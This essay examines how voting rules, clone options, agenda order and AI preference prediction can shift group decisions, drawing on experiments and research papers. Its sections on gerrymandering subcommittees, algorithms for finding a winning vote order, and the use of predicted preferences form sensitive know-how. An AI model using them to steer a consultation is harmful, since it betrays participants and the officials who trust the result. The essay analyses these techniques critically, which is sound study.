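A clone is an option so similar to another that every voter ranks the two next to each other. Adding one can change the winner under the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. If someone adds a lightly reworded copy of B, and every voter ranks it just below the original, B wins by 7 points to A's 6.

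| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, copy | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B, copy, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 to 6, although three of the five voters still prefer A. If there are *k* versions of B, including the original, and everyone ranks them in the same order, A needs the support of more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of voters to win. With two versions the threshold is two thirds, and with ten it rises to about 91 per cent.

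Under plurality, clones have the opposite effect. If 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B, but 30 of those 60 vote for a copy of A, B wins with 40 votes to 30 each for A and its copy.

Software that merges near-duplicate statements before a vote can change the result. Under Borda, merging removes the advantage a position gains when someone submits it in many versions. Under plurality, merging can let a position win when its supporters would otherwise have split their votes between versions. A developer may set the similarity threshold without thinking about either effect. A convener who tries several thresholds after seeing the votes and keeps the one that favours a preferred statement is manipulating the count.

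There may be no correct similarity threshold. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) argue in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* that generative AI can produce text at every degree of similarity, from a near-identical paraphrase to a loosely related argument, so no cut-off reliably separates copies from independent content. One statement may also be close to a second, and the second close to a third, while the first and third are clearly different. The software must then count them as one, two or three positions.

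### Rules that resist clones

Another approach is to use a rule that is independent of clones, meaning that adding or removing a clone does not change which position wins. Nicolaus Tideman proposed this requirement in 1987. Instant runoff meets it, and so do two rules based on head-to-head results. Ranked Pairs accepts these results from the largest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle. Schulze's rule compares the strongest chains of victories between options.

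Real options are seldom perfect clones, however. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proved that with four or more options, all three rules can fail even when two options come arbitrarily close to being clones. One of his constructions, with 405 voters, gives these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | A, B, C, D |
| 100 | B, A, C, D |
| 100 | D, A, B, C |
| 101 | C, D, A, B |
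| 2 | A, D, B, C |
| 2 | B, D, A, C |

All but four of the voters rank A and B next to each other. With all four options on the ballot, instant runoff eliminates D, then C, and elects A. If software removes either A or B as a duplicate, C is eliminated first and D beats whichever of A and B remains by 203 votes to 202.

This example is deliberately extreme, and the evidence from real ballots is more reassuring. Delemazure examined 1,070 sets of rankings from Scottish local elections, 48 figure-skating competitions and 2,581 small groups that ranked statements from the Habermas Machine. The Scottish ballots contained no perfect clones, but they did contain 664 pairs of candidates whom at least 80 per cent of voters ranked next to each other. In 99.4 per cent of those pairs, both candidates came from the same party. Across the three datasets, the closer two options were to being clones, the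 less often removing one changed the winner, especially under rules that resist perfect clones.

Developers of language models have a similar problem when they train on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to build a reward function, which scores answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard algorithm ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the dataset. This is close to a Borda count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) says that the Borda count "badly violates" independence of clones.

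Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the original descriptions, the standard algorithm gave those about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art scored highest, though the annotators' tastes had not changed.

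Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, so near-copies split a region between them. The researchers proved that adding a sufficiently close copy hardly changes the scores, and in the Paris test the average scores stayed roughly the same. The test was a single artificial case, so it doesn't show how often clones distort real training data.

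Weight can be split very unevenly within a pair. In one of their geometric examples, adding a near-copy raised the pair's combined weight only from 0.375 to 0.42, but the copy received 0.395 and the original was left with 0.025. This hardly matters if the two statements say the same thing, but small differences in wording can matter a great deal in a consultation, and a near-copy submitted late could displace the statement it imitated.

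Berriaud and colleagues designed a method for online feeds that does not rely on a single similarity threshold. At each level of similarity, it links all posts that are at least that similar. It treats posts with exactly the same links as one group, gives every group an equal share of attention, and averages the shares over many levels. If a feed shows all posts equally often, someone who adds 900 copies to 100 existing posts gets 90 per cent of the attention. Under the new method, the most attention a campaign can gain depends on how much its copies differ from one another, not on how many there are.

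The developer still has to decide how to measure similarity and at what distance two posts count as unrelated. Those decisions also need scrutiny, since a measure based on vocabulary will group posts differently from one based on policy. Discounting copies makes sense for options but not for people. If 900 residents independently object to the same road, their letters may look like copies, and a system that gives them the weight of only a few letters will undercount the residents.

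### When the questions are connected

So far the group has been choosing one option from a list, but groups also answer sets of connected questions. A majority vote on each question can then produce answers that contradict one another. Suppose three judges must decide whether a tenant owes damages, which she does if and only if the lease was valid and she broke it.

| | Was the lease valid? | Did she break it? | Does she owe damages? |
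|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the court's majority votes on the premises and on the conclusion contradict each other. The tenant pays if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes directly on the conclusion. Lawyers call this pattern the doctrinal paradox, and it gave rise to the theory of judgment aggregation.

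A group can avoid contradicting itself by deciding questions in sequence and letting earlier answers bind later ones. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, shows that the order of the questions can then change the outcome. In one example, a government of three ministers considers more spending on education, health care and defence. Each minister supports two of the increases, and each increase has two supporters. All three ministers oppose higher taxes, and all agree that funding all three increases would require them. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out a rise, approve education and health care, and then have to refuse defence despite its majority. If they vote on spending first, all three increases pass, and the government has to raise taxes against the wishes of every minister.

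List proved that the order in which a group decides questions can reverse its answer to one of them exactly when the group's majority views, taken in different combinations, imply both yes and no. This can happen even when every member's views are fully consistent, although it can't happen to such a member deciding alone. If members may hold any consistent set of views, no rule that treats them equally and answers every question can rule out the problem. Members can also have a reason to misstate their views because of it.

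A chair can also change the questions. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) describes a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, though he knows that most members disagree. He replaces that question on the agenda with two others.

| | Will the economy grow? | If it grows, will prices rise? | Will prices rise? (removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
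| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | No | No |
| Board's majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board approves both new propositions, which together imply that prices will rise. The chair produces this result just by splitting the question, without anyone changing their mind.

Dietrich asks which rules would prevent this. A good rule would never reverse the answer to one question because someone added or removed another. It would also preserve any view that all members share, including one that follows from their answers. For almost all agendas, only a dictatorship guarantees both. The exceptions are agendas with at most two issues and nested agendas, such as whether prices will rise by at most 1, 2 or 3 per cent. Majority voting works on a nested agenda because the group's answers match those of the median member, much as in the town choosing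 a level of spending. If the protection must cover every implied view, not just unanimous ones, then only dictatorships and rules that ignore the members remain for any agenda with more than one issue.

An AI system that breaks a policy question into short statements is in a similar position to the bank's chair. Suppose most residents agree that traffic in the centre is too heavy, and most agree that if it is too heavy, the city should charge drivers. The system could report, based on these answers, that residents want a charge, even if most of them would vote against one. Asking about the charge directly would expose the conflict, though the council would still have to decide which majority to follow.

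### When the result is a summary

Many consultations end with a short list of comments for officials to read, and the method of choosing that list is also a counting rule. The main list on Polis shows the comments with the most support among people who saw them. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) observes that this works like approval voting. If 51 per cent of participants agree with one set of comments and 49 per cent with another, the list contains only comments from the first set.

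A condition called justified representation guards against this. If the list has room for ten comments, the condition requires that whenever a tenth of the participants all agree with some comment, at least one of them agrees with something on the list. This guarantees the 49 per cent only one comment out of ten, although they make up nearly half the participants.

The same issue arises in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Suppose 60 residents north of a river support three northern projects, 40 south of it support three southern ones, and each project costs a third of the budget. Funding the most popular projects leaves the south with nothing. If each resident instead controls an equal share of the budget, the southerners can pay for one project themselves.

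The choice of method also affects how much one participant can distort a summary. Behrens and colleagues imagine 27 people who each name an ideal room temperature between 11°C and 39°C, while software reports three representative values. One method minimises the squared distance from each person to the nearest value, which gives 15, 25 and 35. If the person who wants 32°C claims to want 55°C, the values become about 17.9, 32.8 and 55, and his real preference now looks like the middle ground. If the software minimises plain distances instead, the same lie produces 15, 25 and 36, which doesn't help him. A developer could easily treat this choice as a technical detail.

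In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) ran a randomised trial with a nationally representative US sample to compare the clustering summary that Polis uses with two alternatives. One drew on social choice theory and aimed to cover all perspectives. The other drew on argumentation theory and aimed to keep the comments within each perspective consistent. Participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice method consistently did better than Polis's.

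Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference came from who happened to see which summary. But the study measured whether people felt represented, and someone who has read only a summary may not know what it left out. Venkat also concluded that the social-choice method needed more theoretical work before it would be fully suited to real consultations.

### How often the rules disagree

In many elections the choice of rule makes no difference. Plurality, instant runoff, Borda and head-to-head comparison all elect the majority's choice when there are only two options. When there are more, all of these except Borda are certain to elect an option that more than half the voters rank first. Borda can reject such an option, as it did after someone added the copy of B.

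Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, so they can disagree only when there is none. Delemazure cites research finding that most elections with many voters have a Condorcet winner, and that the rest generally have a top cycle of no more than three options. A convener choosing between only these two rules would therefore seldom gain anything by looking at the votes first.

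This does not mean that all reasonable rules usually agree. In the co-operative, B is the Condorcet winner but loses under both plurality and instant runoff. Something similar happened in the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Kurt Wright led on first choices, Bob Kiss won the instant runoff, and Andy Montroll would have beaten either of them head to head. Measuring how common such cases are requires ballots with full rankings, which plurality elections never collect. Research on large elections is also a weak guide to a panel of five people ranking four AI-written statements, where a single changed ballot can reverse a head-to-head result.

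## Does agenda control work on real groups of people?

The aviation club in Riker's example was real, and two of its members were academics, Michael Levine and Charles Plott, who describe the episode in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club had to decide how many aircraft to have in its fleet, and of which types. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets down to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. They were to meet once more and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda.

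A few hundred possible fleets are too many to vote on one by one, so somebody has to break the choice into smaller questions. If a group decides size and type separately, for example, it never compares whole fleets, and it may never vote on one that most members would prefer to the winner. The club chose the fleet that Levine and Plott had been steering it towards.

One meeting is weak evidence that the agenda was responsible, because no second club voted on the same fleets under a different agenda. Levine and Plott thought that control of the agenda alone could decide the outcome within some range of circumstances, but they did not know how wide that range was. Laboratory experiments can provide stronger evidence because the experimenter pays people according to which option wins. The experimenter therefore knows how each person ranks the options and can work out what the group would have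 chosen under other rules.

### Ten people and fifteen options

Plott later helped build a much harder test. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob (2017) had two groups of ten Caltech students choose repeatedly from fifteen options, labelled A to O. Each student had a private ranking of the options and earned $2.50 if the group chose her top-ranked one. The payment fell in equal steps to 17 cents for her bottom-ranked option.

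The designer could only divide the ten people into two subcommittees of five, give each subcommittee seven options to choose from, and set its rules. He could not talk to anyone, change a ranking or remove an option. Each subcommittee picked one option by majority vote, and then all ten people voted between the two winners. Option O, which everyone ranked last, was the fallback if a vote produced no decision.

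Option A should have been hard to stop. It was a Condorcet winner that beat thirteen of its rivals by 6 to 4 and O unanimously, and every student ranked it sixth or seventh, so it was a compromise that nobody loved or hated. Option K was a much weaker candidate. Six of the ten ranked it tenth or lower, and the only options it could beat head to head were N and O. Yet the designer aimed for K six times and got it six times, using this arrangement:

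| Who votes | Options | First choices among those options | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1, 5, 6, 7, 10 | A, B, D, G, I, K, L | K 3, G 1, L 1 | K |
| Members 2, 3, 4, 8, 9 | C, E, F, H, J, M, N | N 3, J 1, M 1 | N |
| All ten | K, N | K 6, N 4 | K |

Only four of the ten students preferred K to A. The designer put three of them in the same subcommittee, where they formed a majority. One of those three liked C, E, H and M better than K, so the designer sent those four options to the other subcommittee. There he used the same method to promote N, which he wanted only because it would lose to K. The technique is essentially gerrymandering, with subcommittees in place of districts. The students earned a total of $12.83 from K and would have earned $16.36 from A.

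The designer tried five targets in this version and hit them in 27 of 30 trials. Random choice among the fifteen options would have hit about two. All three misses came from the same group of students. But Plott and Merlob left some options out of the test, partly because no division of people and options would have made them win.

In another version, only the chair of a subcommittee could second an amendment, so no amendment came to a vote without the chair's consent. This is easier for the designer, who needs to know little more than which option each possible chair likes best. But it worked less well. The target won only 10 of 30 trials, and A won about as often. Once the chair's favourite is on the floor, the chair can keep it there by refusing to second anything else, but the chair cannot make the subcommittee move to it in the first place. A is just as secure once it is on the floor,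 because a majority will vote down anything else.

Plott and Merlob then asked the students what they thought of the two versions.

| | Version without special chairs | Version with powerful chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the target won | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Students who called the process fair | 55% | 15% |
| Students who said the results reflected preferences | 80% | 25% |

The students' complaints were a poor guide to where the manipulation was. They objected to the version with a chair, which usually failed to manipulate them, but most accepted the version with subcommittees, which nearly always succeeded. This is probably because they could see that the chair had a power they lacked, but their screens didn't show why they were in one subcommittee and not the other. Plott and Merlob conclude that participants considered the process fair, but 55 per cent of twenty people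 is weak support for that.

Plott and Merlob call the science morally neutral, because a group could use the same theory to protect itself. That is fair, but the group would have to know the theory, and these students did not when they came to the laboratory. They also suggest that a manipulator could present such rules to an unsuspecting group as a way to simplify a difficult decision.

### What happens when anyone can make a proposal

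*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), by Morris Fiorina and Plott, tested what groups do when nobody controls the agenda. Most later work builds on its experiments. Committees of five people had to agree on a point on a plane, and each member earned more the closer the point was to her own ideal. Any member could propose an amendment. The experiments compared committees whose ideal points were arranged so that one point could beat all others in a majority vote with committees that had no such point.

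When an unbeatable point existed, it predicted the committees' choices better than any of the rival theories that Fiorina and Plott tested. The choices were on average 4.8 units from that point when real money was at stake and more than 20 units away when the stakes were low. When no unbeatable point existed, McKelvey's theorem implied that a chain of majority votes could lead almost anywhere. The committees' choices were less predictable in this case, but far less scattered than some theorists had expected.

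These committees each made only one decision. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) took two of the original arrangements of ideal points and had committees decide repeatedly. Committees with an unbeatable point drifted away from it over time, and those without one behaved in much the same way. So an unbeatable option seems to protect a group less than the theory predicts, and lacking one seems less dangerous. The long chains in the chaos theorem need somebody to choose each link, and nobody can do that in a committee where anyone can make a proposal.

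Giving one member the sole power to propose amendments changes the result. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, used the same ideal points with MBA students, who earned points towards their course grades. In seven committees, anyone could propose amendments, and the choices were on average only 2.2 units from the predicted point. In eight others, only one member could. That member's ideal was about 131 units from the predicted point, far from everyone else's. On average, these committees chose a point roughly a third of the way from the predicted point to that member's ideal.

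A third of the way is a large gain from a single rule, but much less than the setter model would suggest. If a committee failed to agree, it got a fallback so bad that every member would have been better off accepting the proposer's ideal, so the proposer could have offered that and nothing else. None of the eight proposers got their ideal, and one committee settled exactly on the point predicted without any special proposer. These students met face to face and could discuss the motions, whereas those in Plott and Merlob's laboratory sat at separate terminals and could not speak. Discussion may have made it harder to insist on a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but the experiment did not vary whether members could talk.

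A member of the public who spends ten minutes on an online consultation has little to gain or lose from her answers. If such people behave like the badly paid committees in the laboratory, their choices will be harder to predict, and a plan that depends on predicting them will fail more often.

### Chairs who control only the order

Many chairs cannot add or remove proposals but can decide the order in which they are voted on. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy studied a case where this should give the chair no power. Committees of three voted yes or no on three separate proposals. Each proposal gave a different member six points and took two points from each of the others. If all three passed, everyone gained two points.

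Selfish members who think ahead will reject all three proposals, whatever the order. The last proposal fails because two of the three members lose from it. Voting for an earlier proposal can't win support for a later one, because a member whose proposal has already passed has no selfish reason to return the favour. But people do return favours, and they expect others to. When a computer set the order at random and everyone could see how the others voted, members backed a proposal that would lose them points 67 per cent of the time if it came first, 40 per cent if second and 15 per cent if last. Members have a reason to build up goodwill while their own proposals are still to come, but by the last vote, two of the three no longer need it.

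Most chairs worked this out. They put their own proposal first in 61 per cent of cases, second in 31 per cent and last in 8 per cent, and put it first more often as the experiment went on. Everyone knew that the chair had chosen the order and could see whom it helped. Members whose proposals came last punished chairs for going first, especially when the ballot was secret. In secret ballots, they voted for the chair's proposal only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when the first proposal belonged to an ordinary member. Members in second place, who could hope for the chair's help next, were more likely to support a chair than an ordinary member. On balance, the punishment was too weak to stop chairs from going first.

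Open ballots made the chair stronger. When the chair went first, the other members supported the chair 74 per cent of the time if votes were public and 37 per cent if they were secret. People trusted one another more when they could see who had kept a bargain, and that trust made going first valuable. Publishing every vote, an obvious remedy for abuse by a chair, would have helped the chair in this experiment.

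These chairs did more than exploit the others. When ballots were secret, chairs whose own proposal had passed first voted for the last proposal 48 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for ordinary members in the same position. Committees with a chair also tended to pass more proposals than committees with a random order, and every proposal that passed raised the group's total payoff. Fischbacher and Schudy's result is still evidence that informed and far-sighted members may not be enough to neutralise a chair. The order mattered even though these members knew one another's payoffs, saw the chair's choice and thought about later votes.

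### Riker's cases and Mackie's reply

Riker thought that history was full of similar manoeuvres. He believed that majority cycles were common and that skilled politicians used them to make democratic results arbitrary. One of his cases is a 1956 school-building bill in the US House of Representatives. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted it and then rejected the amended bill. In Riker's interpretation, some opponents of the bill had voted for the amendment to drive away the bill's southern supporters.

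Riker also saw a cycle here. The amended bill beat the original but lost to having no bill, and the original would have beaten having no bill. The House never took that last vote, so Riker inferred the result from what he believed the members wanted. His own account also casts doubt on the first result, because if some members voted for the amendment only to sink the bill, their votes do not show that a majority preferred the amended version.

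Most historical claims about cycles face this difficulty, because legislatures record votes, not complete rankings. Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, re-examined every serious example he could find, including Riker's argument that manipulation of the issues led to the American Civil War. He concluded that cycles, agenda control and strategic voting are not frequent, harmful or incurable enough to trouble a believer in democracy. He repeatedly objected that Riker's accounts require some politicians to have acted irrationally. He also disputed Riker's claim to have found a cycle in the debates of the Constitutional Convention.

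The evidence favours Mackie on how common cycles are. Laboratory committees do not behave chaotically even when their preferences allow it, and Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, observes that large, arbitrary swings in policy are rare in real politics. The objection about irrational politicians is also strong for legislatures, because experienced politicians know roughly what their rivals want and have good reason to think ahead. It is weaker for a group of strangers who see only their own screens.

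Even if majority cycles are rare, agenda control need not be, because it can work without one. The students in Plott and Merlob's experiment had no majority cycle, yet in the version without special chairs the designer still beat their Condorcet winner in almost every trial. The 1956 bill may be a similar case. If a majority preferred the original bill to both alternatives, there was no cycle, and the amendment defeated a Condorcet winner. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014), which reviews Riker's programme thirty years on, rightly treats majority cycles and sensitivity to the voting method as separate phenomena. So even if Mackie is right about every alleged cycle in the historical record, a group still needs to ask who drew up its agenda.

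Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether discussion helps by comparing people's rankings before and after deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens learns about an issue and discusses it. Afterwards the rankings were closer to single-peaked, which makes cycles less likely. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. It did not require agreement, since people can share a view of what the dispute is about and still want different things.

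This should make a group harder to manipulate by reordering votes, but it doesn't stop a proposer who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the town choosing a level of spending, every voter had single-peaked preferences, and the proposer could still get far more spending than the median voter wanted.

### What would have stopped the designer

Plott and Merlob published all ten rankings, which show that very little would have had to change for option K to lose.

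Member 7 ranked K fifth and A sixth. If he had ranked them the other way round, A would have beaten K by 3 to 2 in his subcommittee, beaten every other option there, and then beaten N in the final vote. The plan therefore depended on knowing the order of one student's fifth and sixth choices. Plott and Merlob knew it because they had assigned the rankings. Levine and Plott couldn't be as certain of their fellow pilots' preferences, and software that predicts preferences would have to be very accurate to make such a plan work in a group this small. A designer can leave more room for error by choosing a target that wins by wider margins, but fewer targets do.

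The students who voted for N could also have stopped K. Members 2, 3 and 4 controlled their subcommittee, and they chose an option that was bound to lose. All three preferred F to K, and if they had chosen F, it would have beaten K by 6 to 4. But they had no way to plan ahead, because they did not know anyone else's ranking and the subcommittees could not communicate. Under these conditions, 94.5 per cent of all votes on amendments were sincere, which is weak evidence about whether people are capable of strategy. Plott and Merlob themselves say that keeping people uninformed may be a key to successful manipulation.

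An amendment would have been simpler still, but the rules did not allow one. Six of the ten students preferred A to K, so a motion to add A to the final vote would have been enough, even if each student knew only their own ranking. Similarly, Kormendi and Plott's committees stayed close to the predicted point when everyone could propose amendments and moved away from it when only one member could. In Fischbacher and Schudy's committees, everyone knew what the others wanted, but only the chair could change the order. Ignorance and short-sightedness helped some of these agenda setters, but all who gained had a power over the agenda that the other members could not override.

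## Can a computer find the procedure that produces a chosen result?

In Plott and Merlob's experiment, the designer had to divide ten students into two subcommittees and fourteen options into two lists. There are 432,432 ways to do this. A computer that has everyone's rankings and assumes sincere voting could test them all in seconds, but testing every possibility takes too long as the numbers grow. Twenty options can be voted on in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and a machine that tested a billion orders a second would need 77 years to test them all.

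In computer science, the agenda control problem is to decide whether some order of votes makes a chosen option win, given how everyone ranks the options. A computer can solve it for both of the main parliamentary procedures without trying every order.

### Working backwards from the target

Suppose three sincere voters rank four options as A B C D, B C D A and D A B C. In head-to-head votes, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. D loses to two of its three rivals, but it can still win under the amendment procedure, where each new option faces the winner of the previous vote. If the order is C, B, A, D, then B beats C, A beats B, and D beats A.

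The chair can find that order by working backwards from the target. The chair marks every option that the target beats, then every option that one of those beats, and continues until there are no new options to mark. Starting from D, this marks A, and then B and C. If every option is marked, the target can win. The chair puts the options marked last at the start of the agenda and the target at the end, so that any other option that survives a vote eventually meets one that beats it.

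If some options stay unmarked and there are no ties, each unmarked option beats the target and every other marked option. Once an unmarked option enters the voting, no marked option can win, so the target loses in every order. The target can win exactly when a chain of majority wins runs from it through all the other options, such as D beating A, A beating B and B beating C.

This is quick to check because it uses only the head-to-head results, and twenty options have 190 of them. It can also produce results that are hard to defend. Voting in the order B, A, D, C makes C the winner, although all three voters prefer B to C.

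Bredereck and colleagues also found a fast method for the successive procedure, one that builds the agenda from back to front. The chair puts the target last, then looks for an option that no majority prefers to every option already on the agenda, and puts it in front. Voters will reject that option when its turn comes. The chair repeats this step until the agenda is full. If suitable options run out before then, the target cannot win.

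In the earlier example, two voters rank the options A B C, two rank them C B A, and one ranks them B A C. The chair wants A. Only two of the five prefer C to A, so C can go just before A. Only one ranks B above both A and C, so B can go first. The method therefore gives the order B, C, A, which defeats B, the Condorcet winner.

### How often a suitable order exists

A fast method is of little use to a chair if no suitable order exists, and Bredereck and colleagues seldom found one in real voting data. They used 135 sets of rankings from a public library of preference data, each with between 5 and 14,081 voters. For each set, they calculated the share of losing options that could have won under some order if everyone voted sincerely.

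| | 3 or 4 options (108 sets) | 5 or more options (27 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment procedure | 0% | 3.5% |
| Successive procedure | 15.7% | 8.1% |

Under the amendment procedure, reordering could not have changed the winner in any of the 108 sets with three or four options.

Changing the list of options often gives a chair more power than reordering it. Yang studied cases where the order is fixed but the chair can add or remove a limited number of options or voters. Under the amendment procedure, a computer can quickly find which options to add or remove to make a target win, or show that no such change will work. Under the successive procedure, the same problems are hard in general. The amendment procedure therefore makes it easier to find a useful change to the list, although it is better at resisting changes in the order. Finding which voters to remove to make a target win is hard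 in general under both procedures.

### Why hard problems offer weak protection

In the technical sense used here, a problem is "hard" if no known method solves every case quickly as the numbers grow. Some researchers have hoped that such hardness would protect elections, because a manipulator could not find the right move in time.

Missing information also makes the manipulator's problem hard. Bredereck and colleagues considered a chair who knows only part of each voter's ranking. Even if the order is already fixed, it is hard under both procedures to decide whether the target could win for some way of filling the gaps. A cautious manipulator would rather know whether the target wins however the gaps are filled. Deciding this is hard under the amendment procedure but quick under the successive procedure.

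These results describe the worst cases, which a manipulator seldom faces. Many real decisions involve only a few options, and eight options have just 40,320 possible orders. A manipulator also doesn't need certainty, because a computer can fill the gaps in a thousand plausible ways, test each order on all of them, and keep the one that produces the chosen result most often. Yang acknowledges that in experiments, hard election problems have often been solved efficiently on practical cases. Some of Yang's own hardness results also matter less in small cases. Under the successive procedure, for example, finding which options to remove becomes manageable if only a few come after the target on the agenda.

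Computing power was never much of an obstacle to manipulating a committee or a citizens' panel. The chair's main problem is finding out what people want before they vote.

### Predicting preferences from text

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested how well software can predict people's preferences from their own writing. It used 11 datasets from online deliberations, with a total of 1,462 participants. For each participant, the software tried to predict which of two statements she had rated higher by comparing them with a text she had written.

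| Information and method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% |
| Her text, best standard model | 65.2% |
| Her text, model trained to follow opinions instead of wording | 68.6% |
| Her text, plus other participants' votes on the same topic | 77.6% |

The standard models relied heavily on wording. For a harder test, the researchers rewrote each participant's text in two ways. One version kept most of the words but reversed the opinion, for example by changing "legal" to "illegal", and the other expressed the same opinion in different words. The best standard model ranked the version with the same opinion higher 48 per cent of the time, and another did so only 6 per cent of the time. Training on such pairs raised the best model's score to 80 per cent. Blair and colleagues still warn against basing binding decisions on this kind of prediction.

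The best of these methods needed about 50 recorded comparisons on a topic to outperform the model that used text alone. A convener of an online consultation would often have that many votes.

### Predicting preferences from profiles

Another approach is to build a "digital twin", a language model that answers questions as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test so far. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only demographic details and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20.

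An earlier study of the same group of people reported a much higher figure of 88 per cent accuracy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that the researchers got this figure by dividing the raw accuracy, about 72 per cent, by how consistently people repeated their own answers. Neither figure measures how well the model would have done without any personal data. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes a similar point about personality questionnaires, where models can get a low average error by staying close to what most people say.

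Using the data better helps somewhat. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small recent model, GPT-5.4 nano, got 57 per cent of answers on a pricing task exactly right when given a person's full survey. A learned summary of the relevant answers raised that to 62 per cent.

A manipulator may care less about individuals than about majorities, which can be easier to predict. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data collected during Brazil's 2022 presidential election from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than a rule assuming that everyone backs the proposals of the candidate on their side. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of the whole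 group's preferences than the sample alone.

A manipulator needs more accurate predictions of individual choices for a small group than for a large one. Suppose software predicts each person's choice between two options with 77.6 per cent accuracy, and its errors are independent. If a panel of five splits 3 to 2, the software will predict the winner correctly only about 63 per cent of the time. If 100 people split 60 to 40, it will be right about nine times in ten. If a plan depends on predicting three 3-to-2 votes in the small panel, all three predictions will be right only about one time in four.

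The figure for the large group is probably too optimistic, because real errors are not independent. Peng and colleagues found that twins lean towards stereotypes and have ideological biases, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out in a larger group. The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking ten people. This is useful to a convener who can't ask anyone, but a small poll would do as well or better.

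### Rehearsing a decision with AI agents

Without relying on theory, a convener could also run the same decision with AI agents under many procedures and keep the one that gives the best result. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how easy such rehearsals are to run. Four AI buyers and four AI sellers traded under five sets of market rules, with the same values and costs each time. The agents achieved 89 per cent of the possible gains from trade under one set of rules and 56 per cent under another.

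But the ranking of the rules depended on the model. Google's Gemini scored 100 per cent in a call market, where everyone submits sealed bids at once, and only 35 per cent in a continuous auction. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 64 per cent in the call market and 81 per cent in the continuous auction. A convener who rehearsed with one model might learn more about that model than about the people who will take part.

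Simulated parliaments raise the same difficulty. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) had agents debate 100 fictional bills, then removed one stage or influence at a time. Removing the committee stage changed whether a bill became law in 18 per cent of cases, although some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The committee stage lowered the share of bills enacted by 21 percentage points with one model and raised it by 3 with another. All four models were small, and larger ones may agree more closely. Until someone compares such simulations with real groups under the same procedures, they are better for suggesting plans than for choosing one.

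### Language models as agenda setters

In these simulations, people used models to study a procedure, but a model can also hold the chair's power itself. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) tested how well models use that power. Each game had three groups, all represented by the same model, which had orders to do as well as it could for whichever group it was speaking for. Only one of the representatives could make the final offer, and then all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group got a fallback payoff.

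OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played two versions of each of 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, which produced 24 final offers under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 passed, and each left one group worse off than it would have been under the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Every game included a plan that would have helped all three groups, but under unanimity the proposer almost never put it to the vote.

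Ali then ran 60 simpler games under unanimity with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are the payoffs in one of them:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the second group asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second group's representative voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer had asked for 77 points for its own group under a rule that gave everyone a veto, and its group got 41 when it could have had 57. In 54 of the 60 games, the proposer made an offer under which one group would have lost points, and the offer failed.

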